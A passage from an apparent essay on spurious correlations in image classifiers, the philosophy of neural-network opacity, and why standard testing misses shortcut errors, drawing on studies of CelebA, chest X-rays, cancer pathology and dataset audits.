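If $r$ is 0.01, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.8. Reversing that feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to make a prediction with a typical margin of 1 wrong. If conflict cases are as hard to fit as the full set, $r$ is 1 and the spurious weight is zero. The argument depends on the weights growing with the number of examples, which the researchers observed in two image datasets but did not explain.

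A detector of this kind gets its 100 training conflict cases right and still gets new ones wrong. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes this as memorising. A network with more than enough weights to fit every training picture can learn a bare oak by an accidental detail of its photograph, such as the pattern of noise in one corner. Memorising a picture doesn't change the network's answers to other pictures, but it does make the weights larger. Suppose that fog hides the branches in 500 of the team's 10,000 photographs. A network that relies on branching must memorise those 500, while one that relies on greenness must memorise only the 100 conflict cases. The tendency towards small weights therefore favours greenness.

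The experiments used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which most blond people are women, and Waterbirds, a dataset built to pair most waterbirds with water backgrounds and most landbirds with land. They measured worst-group error, the error rate on the subgroup where the model does worst. Training gave extra weight to conflict cases, such as blond men, so that every subgroup counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks made no training errors, yet their worst-group error was above 60%, mostly because of errors on blond men. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no large model did better than 42.4%. On both datasets, the larger models had lower average error.

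The extra weight on conflict cases fails in large models because it does not change which separating weights are smallest. The number of conflict cases does matter. In simulated data with equal numbers of ordinary and conflict cases, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model. A large model also had the lowest worst-group error when noise replaced the spurious feature, which supports the view that memorising hurts only because it makes relying on that feature easy.

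### How common the problem is in standard models

Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training pictures, 1,387 of about 162,000. In *Gradient Starvation*, a standard network trained in the ordinary way classified hair colour with 94.61% accuracy on average but 40.35% on the worst group. The problem can therefore occur even with more than a thousand counterexamples in the training data. Researchers chose CelebA and Waterbirds because they were known to contain a spurious feature, so results on them cannot show how common such features are elsewhere.

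The ImageNet search by Neuhaus and colleagues is better evidence on that point, because it covered every class and found at least one spurious feature in nearly a quarter of them. The true number is probably higher, since they could count only features that a person recognised in a picture. But the share of classes affected doesn't measure how often errors occur, because an empty bird feeder, for example, causes a mistake only when someone photographs one.

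*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* uses ImageNet to study vision transformers, a newer design of network that cuts each picture into 196 square patches. The researchers removed one patch at a time, recorded how far the network's confidence in the right class fell, and compared patches inside a box drawn around the object with those outside it. In some classes, several models relied heavily on patches outside the box for many pictures, and watermarks and backgrounds were common sources of this reliance. Networks of the same design also differed substantially depending on how they were trained. The box is a rough guide to what is spurious, because a tree's leaf colour would count as core, and the water under a duck would count as spurious even where it is useful context.

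### The dispute over texture

For several years, the best-known claim about how image classifiers recognize objects was that they rely on texture. In an experiment published in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks, the standard design at the time, mostly classified them by texture.

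Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colours and fragments of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture than shape did. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

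Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up small shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel.

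This falls short of a refutation for two reasons. By the study's own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, whereas the fine shuffling removed more than 80% of the shape, so the 80% and 28% results come from unequal amounts of removal. The two experiments also measure different things, since one removes a cue and the other puts cues in conflict. The two-weight detector gets every answer right when greenness is absent, which would suggest that it hardly needs greenness, and every answer wrong when greenness conflicts, which would suggest that it uses nothing else. Networks could likewise manage without texture and still follow it when it disagrees with shape. The objections to the mixed pictures weaken the claim that networks are texture-biased by nature, but the team could not predict from either experiment alone what its detector will do in January.

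### Larger models and broader data

The objection that these faults belong to small models and narrow datasets, and will disappear as both grow, has some merit. With a modern training recipe, which included more varied alterations of the pictures and a longer schedule, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy under the fine shuffling instead of 28%. The network's design was the same, so at least part of the narrowness came from its training. But Burgert and colleagues also found that some efficient modern networks still depended strongly on local shape, and that what networks rely on varies by field. Models for medical images relied on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

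"Scale" covers several changes that should have different effects. Adding weights without changing the data increased error on the worst-performing group in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, although their networks were far smaller than today's and they did not test models pretrained on very large datasets. Adding photographs from the same source should do little, because the balance point for $s$ depends on the share of conflict cases, not their number. A million pictures from summer walks would contain 10,000 conflict cases, and $s$ would still settle at 2.3. Adding winter photographs to raise the share to 10% would lower $s$ to 1.1, and raising it to 50% would lower $s$ to zero. The calculation assumes two idealized features, but it shows why more varied data should help more than more data of the same kind.

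Broader data can bring in new associations. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) cite studies reporting that foundation models, which are trained on large, varied datasets for many later uses, still learn features unrelated to the task. The studies also report that models for examining tissue samples encode which scanner made an image and how the laboratory prepared the slide. If slides are pooled from many hospitals and one hospital sees more cancer than another, knowing which scanner made an image helps predict the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor self-supervised training (learning from images without labels) solves the problem by itself. Their conclusion rests on other researchers' studies and leaves open whether the largest models rely on spurious features less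 often than small ones do.

The scanner case suggests why the answer may differ between features. Winter photographs contradict the rule that trees are green, but they don't contradict a rule based on the watermark that one photographer puts on every picture of an oak. For that, the team would need pictures of oaks without the watermark, or of other things with it, and would collect them deliberately only if someone had already thought of watermarks.

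## What it means that a classifier is opaque

The second premise of the argument is that nobody can read off from a trained network which features it uses, even though every step of its calculation can be inspected. The team can print every weight in its tree detector, feed in a photograph of a bare oak, and redo each multiplication and addition to reach the same score as the computer. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that networks are "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense, even when they have billions of weights. But someone who redid the whole calculation would still not know whether the missing leaves had changed the answer.

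A classifier is opaque partly because its computation takes too long for a person to follow. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than three years to work through a network with 100 million weights, each used once. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it could be slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that a person who had checked every step might still not understand how the steps together produce the result, or how much each contributed.

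A computation can be long and still be transparent. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof of the Four Color Theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Their computer ran for over a month to check 1,834 graphs, and nobody can check the result by hand. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, still call the program transparent, because its makers could say at any moment which graph it was testing and how. They contrast it with an imagined neural network that has learned to recognise four-colorable graphs and has never misclassified one. Its users could say which graph it was working on, but not how it was judging that graph. They lack a description of the procedure that is both accurate and short enough to follow.

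### Who is ignorant, and of what

Under Humphreys's 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe its result. The definition is easy to satisfy because one unknown element is enough. The same detector can be opaque to a forester but not to an engineer, and it can be opaque to someone this year but not next year.

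Others use a stronger definition. Duede calls a process opaque when a scientist cannot possibly know all the relevant factors. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, distinguishes three levels. Opacity is "shallow" if the people whom a system affects do not know what it does, "standard" if the analysts do not know either, and "deep" if the analysts could not possibly know. The second premise requires only standard opacity, because an error stays hidden for now if today's experts cannot find its basis, even if a better method might reveal it later.

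Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers sometimes use "opacity" for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people who face it. The two senses have different causes. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, lists three causes: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy, and a programming course would help with the illiteracy. The tree team already has the weights and the training, so only Burrell's last cause can explain why they are stuck.

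The remaining definitions differ in what people don't know. Creel distinguishes knowing what rule a computer system follows (functional transparency) from knowing how its code carries out the rule (structural transparency) and knowing what happened in one run on particular hardware and data (run transparency). Florian Boge separates not knowing how a network learns from not knowing what it has learned. Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses "learning opacity" more broadly, to mean not understanding how the weights evolve during training.

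| Kind of opacity | What the tree team would be unable to say |
|---|---|
| Functional (Creel) | Which rule turns a photograph into "tree" or "no tree" |
| Structural (Creel) | How the weights and units carry out that rule |
| Run (Creel) | Whether a damaged file or a faulty chip affected this score |
| How it learns (Boge) | How training altered the detector in response to the photographs |
| What it learned (Boge) | Which patterns in the photographs the detector exploits |
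| Inference (Søgaard) | Why a bare oak leads to "no tree" |
| Training (Søgaard) | How the photographs led to these weights |
| Learning (Stein and Raidl) | Why the weights changed as they did, or why training was slow |

Creel argues that one of her kinds of transparency does not guarantee another. For example, two widely used cosmology programs implemented the same model, and physicists discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. They knew the rule but had missed how the code departed from it. A neural network's code, by contrast, is short and standard, but people don't know the rule that its trained weights implement.

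The second premise concerns functional opacity, what-opacity and inference-opacity, not how the network came to be as it is. Søgaard gives an argument for keeping these apart. A network starts training with random weights, so there is a minute chance that its starting weights would exactly match those another network reached after seeing a million pictures. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand, although one had never been trained.

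This limits what we can conclude from Stein and Raidl's analysis. They treat training as a complex system, like a climate or a population of predators and prey, and identify three sources of difficulty: training is sensitive to the initial weights, it is sensitive to the data and their order, and it contains feedback, since the correction to each weight depends on all the others. In one experiment they cite, the choice of starting distribution changed test error by up to 12%. In another, an invisible change to one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. The people running such experiments have complete access to the training process and still cannot predict how it will go, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible.

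Even if they are right, the team could still photograph the same trees in July and January and find out that its finished detector depends on leaves. *The Opacity of Descent* (2026) makes the related claim that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find and understand it only afterwards. For the second premise, understanding it afterwards is soon enough, provided that this happens before the detector is in use. Researchers also have some foresight, since the preference for simple features would have led many of them to guess that the detector would rely on greenness.

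### What makes a network hard to read

Søgaard tests possible causes of opacity by starting with a model that everyone finds transparent and adding one property of neural networks at a time. The starting model might be a small decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, or a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines probabilities that anyone can get by counting examples. If adding a property makes the model opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity.

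Continuity does not explain opacity, because naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and people follow it without difficulty. Nonlinearity does not explain it either. A decision tree that answers 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, computes a nonlinear function that anyone can understand. The third candidate is "instrumentality", which means that a model contains quantities with no defined meaning of their own. Søgaard compares these quantities to mass, which physicists could treat as shorthand for volume times density, and finds that a small model with a few of them is still readable.

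Size alone can make a classifier's decisions opaque. A short film review might count as positive because eight favorable words outweigh four unfavorable ones. As reviews grow longer, too many words matter for a person to hold in mind, and this kind of explanation is no longer possible. Size does not make training opaque, however, since each probability in an enormous naive Bayes model still comes from a simple count. Incremental learning, in which a model learns from small batches in a way that depends on their order, is enough to make training opaque unless every order is guaranteed to lead to the same result.

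The two-weight tree detector is transparent, as Søgaard would expect. Its weights are 0.1 for branching and 0.3 for greenness, and anyone can see from an ordinary tree's values that greenness contributes nine-tenths of the score. Even its training is transparent. It learns incrementally, but every example pushes the weights in the same direction, so the order of the examples makes no difference.

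But the detector is readable only because its inputs have names. If its two inputs were the activities of unlabelled units at the top of a deep network, we could learn nothing about trees from the weights 0.1 and 0.3. This seems to support the view that instrumentality causes opacity. Søgaard answers that a hidden quantity is hard to interpret only when it depends on many inputs in a complicated way, which makes size the cause again. That seems right, but then "size" has to include everything needed to compute the inputs, so a model with two weights on top of a hundred million others is not small.

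Now take a linear detector with a million weights, one for each number in a large photograph. Suppose that the weights are all positive for green values in the upper half of the picture and zero everywhere else. The detector has a million weights, and one sentence describes it. Suppose instead that the weights look like noise, and that in a certain photograph 500,500 of the products are $+0.001$ while 499,500 are $-0.001$. The score is then

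$$(500{,}500 - 499{,}500) \times 0.001 = 1,$$

and no short list of pixels accounts for it. The two detectors are equally large, so the number of weights cannot be what separates them. A better measure would be the length of the shortest description that is still faithful to the model.

Søgaard comes close to this when he compares explaining a network to summarising a long novel, where a shorter summary must leave more out. He notes that some methods can remove 19 of every 20 weights with little loss of accuracy, but that still leaves 50,000 of a million. Whether a given network has a much shorter faithful description is an empirical question. His finding that size is sufficient for opacity therefore doesn't show that the tree detector's basis can't be discovered, since the whole basis might be "mostly green, upper half".

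Critics might also object that Søgaard adds the properties separately, whereas real networks have them all at once. He replies that he knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, whatever its other properties. He offers this as a bold hypothesis rather than a proof.

### Units with several meanings

Many units in a classifier respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to shorten the description by saying what each unit detects, such as branches or brick. A network can benefit from this arrangement when it has more features to represent than units.

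Suppose a layer has four units and needs to represent six features: branches, brick, wire mesh, water, faces and fur. With one unit for each feature it would run out after four. But four units form six different pairs, so each feature can activate a pair of its own. Let branches activate units 1 and 2, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activities of those units. A unit in the next layer can recover the feature by computing

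$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1).$$

If branches are present, both activities are 1 and the result is 1. Any other feature activates at most one of the two units, so the result is 0. Each of the four units now responds to three of the six features, so someone who sees that unit 1 is active knows only that one of three unrelated features may be in the picture.

This arrangement works well only if the features seldom appear together. If water activates units 3 and 4, a tree beside a lake activates all four units, and the next layer would detect all six features at once. Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to reproduce more features than they had units. The networks represented rare features with overlapping combinations of units, but when the features were common, they represented only the most important ones.

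If each feature is represented by a pair of units, a thousand units could hold 499,500 features. A unit can also mix features even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own, because nothing in the loss favors one meaning per unit. A layer's printed activities are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how features map to units. Researchers try to recover these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity in terms of a much larger dictionary of features. The toy example suggests that this is possible in principle, since someone who knew the pairs could read the features from the layer.

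### The mechanism and the association

Much of the literature on opacity conflates two things a person might not know about a classifier. One is the mechanism, meaning how the weights and units turn a picture into an answer. The other is the association, meaning which feature of the picture the answer depends on and how that feature relates to the label. The second premise is about the association.

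People can learn the association without learning the mechanism. In *What is the Machine Learning?* (2018), Chang and colleagues identified what networks were using to pick out signs of a hypothetical particle in simulated collision data, without examining the networks' weights. They removed the information about one physical quantity at a time and checked how well a network could still tell signal from background. In one version of the problem, removing the mass reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network kept some ability until they also removed a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles.

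Duede describes a similar case in mathematics. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots, the signature, from their geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. By measuring how strongly the loss responded to each input, they found the three geometric quantities that mattered most, and mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture. Duede argues that the network's opacity did no harm because the mathematicians justified their result by other means. But the network's basis was also fairly easy to find, because the inputs were already named quantities and the researchers could search through them. When the input is a photograph, the named quantities are only pixel values, not features such as branching.

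A classifier's owner can also know the mechanism without knowing the association. The noisy linear detector is an example, since its mechanism is just a weighted sum. Its owner can calculate exactly how any given edit would change the score. For example, adding a fixed green tint to the sky adds the same amount to the score of every photograph. But this calculation helps only if the owner has already thought to check for a green tint.

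Suppose that an engineer traces an answer of "tree" to a unit that responds to a dark patch in the lower left corner. The engineer now knows the mechanism but may still not know why dark corners go with trees. Tree trunks may tend to stand there, or a photographer with a faulty lens may have taken many of the tree pictures. Inspecting the network cannot settle this, because the answer lies in how people took the pictures. Creel makes a related point about risk scores in criminal justice, where the number of past arrests reflects racial differences in policing. Someone who does not know how the data arose cannot learn this by studying the algorithm or its code.

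Showing that a network is opaque in Humphreys's sense therefore does not establish the second premise. A network has countless relevant elements that nobody knows, but a simple experiment may still reveal the basis of its classifications. Supporting the premise requires cases in which people look for the association itself and fail to find it.

### Race in X-rays

The best-known case of this kind comes from radiology. Gichoya, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists know of no way to do this from a chest X-ray. The networks did it with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99, and they kept this ability on images from other hospitals. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a group gets a higher score for that group than a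 randomly chosen non-member; guessing gives 0.5.)

The researchers then searched for the basis of these predictions. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the patients' diagnoses and, in mammograms, breast density each reached 0.61. Filtering out fine or coarse detail did not remove the ability to predict race, even when people could no longer recognise anything in the picture, and no single region of the body accounted for it.

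This is a much better test of the second premise than a network that nobody has examined. The team knew what the network was predicting, had plausible candidates and tested them. Still, they tested most candidates one at a time, and a network can add up many weak cues. If each cue is independent and normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, then $n$ cues with an AUC of 0.61 each give a combined AUC of

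$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.61)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 45 such cues are enough to reach 0.97. The calculation is idealised and says nothing about what the networks actually used, but it shows how a search could rule out every candidate as the explanation while many of them were part of it.

Two years later, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical settings such as contrast and field of view affected what networks predicted about race in two large public datasets. These settings differed between groups of patients, partly because of how hospitals had collected the images. Adjusting for the differences also reduced a known bias, in which networks missed disease more often in underserved groups. Lotter does not claim that the settings fully explain how networks can predict race,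 and other factors probably contribute.

The case supports the time-relative version of the premise, which Humphreys's definition suggests, because a capable team looked for the basis in 2022 and did not find it. It gives less support to the idea that the basis can never be found, since experiments on the images revealed part of it without anyone having to decode the networks. The networks predicted race correctly, so the prediction was not in itself an error. The danger is that a network trained to find disease could use the same information without anyone intending it to.

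### Are human experts any easier to read?

Some people reply that human experts are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When Eric comes in with bushy eyebrows and shallow breathing at night, she diagnoses apnea, and he suspects she did so because of his eyebrows. Mary cannot tell whether he is right, because people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable and she may not know of her bias. She may not remember her earlier patients' faces either. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than doctors, since every step of a network's computation is available and someone could have recorded its training history.

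The comparison is fair on access, and the distinction between mechanism and association strengthens it. Nobody can inspect Mary's neurons, but a medical board could give her a hundred case files with the photographs swapped and see whether her diagnoses changed with the eyebrows. It could test a network the same way on a million files, without fatigue or guesses about the test's purpose affecting the results.

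However, the board would think of eyebrows because people see much as Mary does and can imagine what might mislead her, and because Eric noticed her looking. A network can rely on a faint pattern in the pixels that no person can see, so a board that only lists the causes it can imagine will tend to leave out the ones that matter. Other doctors also probably don't share Mary's mistake, because they have met other patients, whereas a hospital chain that installs one network in fifty clinics will have the same mistake in all of them.

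The objection succeeds against anyone who would reject a classifier merely because it can't provide reasons for its outputs, since that standard would also rule out doctors. It doesn't affect the second premise, which makes no comparison with people. If Mary's error and the network's are both hidden, Eric has two hidden errors to worry about.

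## Why testing before deployment misses these errors

A team that cannot tell from the weights what its detector relies on can still test the detector before using it. The third premise is that tests on data like the training data cannot show whether the detector relies on a core feature or on another feature that usually appears with it. In practice, whether tests can show this depends on how many cases in the test set have the two features in conflict, and on whether anyone examines those cases separately.

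### Equal scores, different detectors

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained 50 ResNet-50 models that differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The models had almost the same test score, but their scores varied more on stress tests, which use pictures that differ from the training data in some chosen way.

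Suppose two tree detectors each get 99% of the test photographs right. Wherever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2% of the test set. But they could disagree any amount on kinds of pictures that the test set lacks, such as bare oaks.

An easy check is therefore to train several copies of a classifier and look at the pictures on which they disagree, which doesn't require labels. But this works only if the copies have learned different things. With enough training, the two-weight detector ends up relying mostly on greenness whatever its starting weights, so 50 copies of it would all make the same mistake on a tree whose greenness indicates the wrong class.

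### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that conflict cases occur once in 10,000 inputs and that the detector gets every one of them wrong. The probability that a random test set of 5,000 photographs contains none is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61.$$

The team would therefore probably see no sign of the fault. If the detector then processed a million photographs a day, about 100 of them would be conflict cases.

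We can also ask how high the failure rate could be after $n$ tests without a failure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. This is the 95% upper bound: at any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For 5,000 tests the bound is 0.0006, or six failures in 10,000, so the team can't rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 clean tests for that.

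A real detector also makes ordinary mistakes. If it is 99% accurate, it gets about 50 of 5,000 photographs wrong, and one bare oak among those 50 would look like just another difficult picture.

Both calculations raise a single probability to the power $n$, which is valid only if the tests are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. If the 5,000 photographs are frames from 50 walks, and the classifier gets either all or none of the frames from each walk right, the team has only 50 independent observations and the bound rises to 6%.

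A change of season does more damage. Let $e_o$ be the error rate on ordinary pictures, $e_c$ the error rate on conflict cases, and $q$ the share of conflict cases in use. The overall error rate is

$$(1-q)\,e_o + q\,e_c.$$

A test with no errors on 5,000 ordinary pictures bounds $e_o$ at 0.0006 but puts no limit on $e_c$. The bound was correct for July, but if half the pictures in January are conflict cases and the detector gets them all wrong, its error rate that month is at least 50%.

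A team that knows what to look for needs far fewer photographs. If it photographs 300 bare trees on purpose and the detector gets them all right, the upper bound on the detector's error rate for bare trees is 1%. Collecting 300 conflict cases by random sampling, at one in 10,000, would take three million photographs.

Data distributions can shift even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that classified chest X-rays for COVID-19. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, whose collection ran almost a year longer. A drop like this is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on a spurious feature.

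### Chest X-rays and cancer slides

In the best-known story about such a failure, an army trained a neural network to spot tanks. The network did well in tests, but it turned out to have learned to recognize cloudy weather rather than tanks, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days. The details vary between tellings, and nobody has traced the story to an actual experiment.

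In radiology, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays pooled from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from these two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital system reached 0.861 on the same held-out X-rays from the first two. Networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, with more than 99.9% accuracy for the two training systems.

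To check the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one site had ten times the rate of the other, the internal score improved but the score in Indiana did not. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported that networks for detecting COVID-19 also looked accurate in internal tests but failed at new hospitals.

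The Indiana test shows that a team does not always have to guess a spurious feature before testing for it. Zech and colleagues needed only a place where the association no longer held. But an outside test cannot expose a feature if the association also holds there. If all three hospitals had used portable scanners mainly for their sickest patients, a network that recognised those scanners could have passed in Indiana too. A drop in performance may also have another cause. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes a case in which apparent errors could have come from disagreement between two laboratory tests for the same condition.

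The pooled test set contained evidence of the problem. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network within each hospital system, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, both far below the pooled 0.931. Comparing patients from the same hospital removes any advantage the network gets from detecting which hospital they attended.

In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at Warwick made this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They examined models that predict mutations and other molecular markers from microscope images of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial tumours. The study covered 8,221 patients, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

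The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) gives the example of mutations in the BRAF gene, which often occur together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model that has learned to recognise the combination may fail when only one of the two is present. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models only on tumours with this instability, or only on high-grade breast cancers.

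Suppose, for example, that there are equal numbers of high-grade and low-grade tumours, and that a mutation occurs in 80% of the high-grade ones and 20% of the low-grade ones. A model that predicts the mutation from grade alone has an AUC of 0.80 overall. Among high-grade tumours it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5. It is still correct for 80% of those patients because the mutation is common among them, so a team that measured only accuracy could miss the problem.

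The Warwick researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. On some tasks, grade alone gave about 75% accuracy, while the models achieved just over 80%. The comparison shows that a model with good overall accuracy may add little to what a pathologist already knows. It doesn't prove that the models were using grade, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. The falls in performance within subgroups are better evidence of that.

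These results count against the third premise as worded. The data contained the cases needed to expose the shortcut, and the researchers found it by sorting patients they already had. They could do this because laboratories and pathologists had recorded the mutations and grades, whereas the tree team had no record of how green each photograph was.

### Searching for errors that nobody has named

Slice discovery algorithms search for a classifier's weak points without anyone having to specify them in advance. They need a trained model and labelled pictures that weren't used to train it. They represent each picture as a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together, and look for clusters with many errors. A person then looks at each cluster, called a slice, and tries to describe what its pictures have in common.

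In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people get these descriptions right. They asked 15 participants to describe groups of pictures on which an object detector might do badly. Some groups were slices produced by two leading algorithms, and others were random samples of the detector's errors. For each of 180 descriptions, the researchers found more matching pictures and measured whether the detector was less accurate on them.

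The participants were right more often with the slices than with the random errors. However, different people often described the same slice differently, and descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a slice were not significantly more likely to be correct. Suppose a detector misses the tree in 30 of 1,000 photographs of trees, and a slice contains 20 of those misses, all in snow. "It fails in snow" fits every picture in the slice. But if 400 of the photographs show snow and the other ten misses do not, the detector's accuracy in snow is 95%, barely below its overall 97%. It may instead be failing on bare trees, if those 20 were the only bare ones.

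Slice discovery cannot find a group that is missing from the labelled pictures. A test set without pictures of bare trees has no errors on them to cluster, and one or two such errors would probably not form a slice. The method also depends on a person seeing what the pictures in a slice share, so it misses patterns that people can't see.

An audit of the dataset can start before anyone has trained a model. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced one for medical images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. The audit needs a list of recorded attributes for each example, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. For each attribute, it estimates utility (how much information the attribute gives about the label) and detectability (how well a model can infer the attribute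 from the input). An attribute that scores highly on both could become a shortcut.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to a public set of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled benign or malignant:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
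| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Skin colour is fairly easy to detect, but a network would gain nothing by using it as a shortcut because it gives no information about the label here. Image height may indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture, even though it seems irrelevant to cancer. A network could still infer the original height even though the researchers had resized every image before the audit. Using an artificial attribute of similar utility, they estimated that a model relying on such a shortcut could lose about 0.2 in AUC in the worst case. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a value, such as a temperature reading, was missing.

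Drenkow and colleagues write that their audit would have automatically found shortcuts that earlier researchers discovered by hand, such as chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. That seems too strong, since someone would first have to record which X-rays show a drain. A recorded attribute can sometimes stand in for an unrecorded one, as image height may for the camera, but only by luck. The audit also misses any attribute that never varies in the data. If the tree team took all its pictures in July, with and without trees, the month gives no information about the label and has zero utility, even though a change of month will break the detector.

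For text, Ravuru and Srivastava automate the guessing as well. Their program, UNMASK, shows a language model batches of training texts without their labels and prompts it to propose patterns that might be shortcuts. The language model must write each pattern as a test that a computer can run, such as whether a particular word appears. UNMASK runs these tests on the training set, keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label, and checks the link again on a separate part of the data. It then tests whether the classifier uses a pattern by having a language model remove it from texts while keeping their meaning, and measuring how far the probability of the associated label falls.

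UNMASK tested classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. It confirmed nine of ten patterns in a network called BERT but only six in RoBERTa, a related network trained on the same task. A pattern in the data is therefore a poor guide to what a particular classifier has learned. In sentiment classification, UNMASK found no pattern that the classifier exploited.

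UNMASK also depends on conflict cases, which are texts that contain a pattern but do not have the label associated with it. Before editing any texts, it checks whether the classifier tends to give these cases the associated label, and it cannot do this if the training data contain none. Researchers already knew about two of the shortcuts it found in the sentence pairs, negation and overlapping words. The language model's own training data may have described them, so finding them again is weaker evidence that UNMASK could find a shortcut nobody has described. A short program must also be able to test for the pattern, which is much harder to arrange for a photograph than for a sentence.

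Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, therefore generate pictures for their tests. Their tool, Detect, needs an image generator trained on the same kind of pictures as the classifier. It changes one of the generator's internal settings at a time, to produce pairs of pictures $x$ and $x'$ that ideally differ in one feature, and checks whether

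$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau,$$

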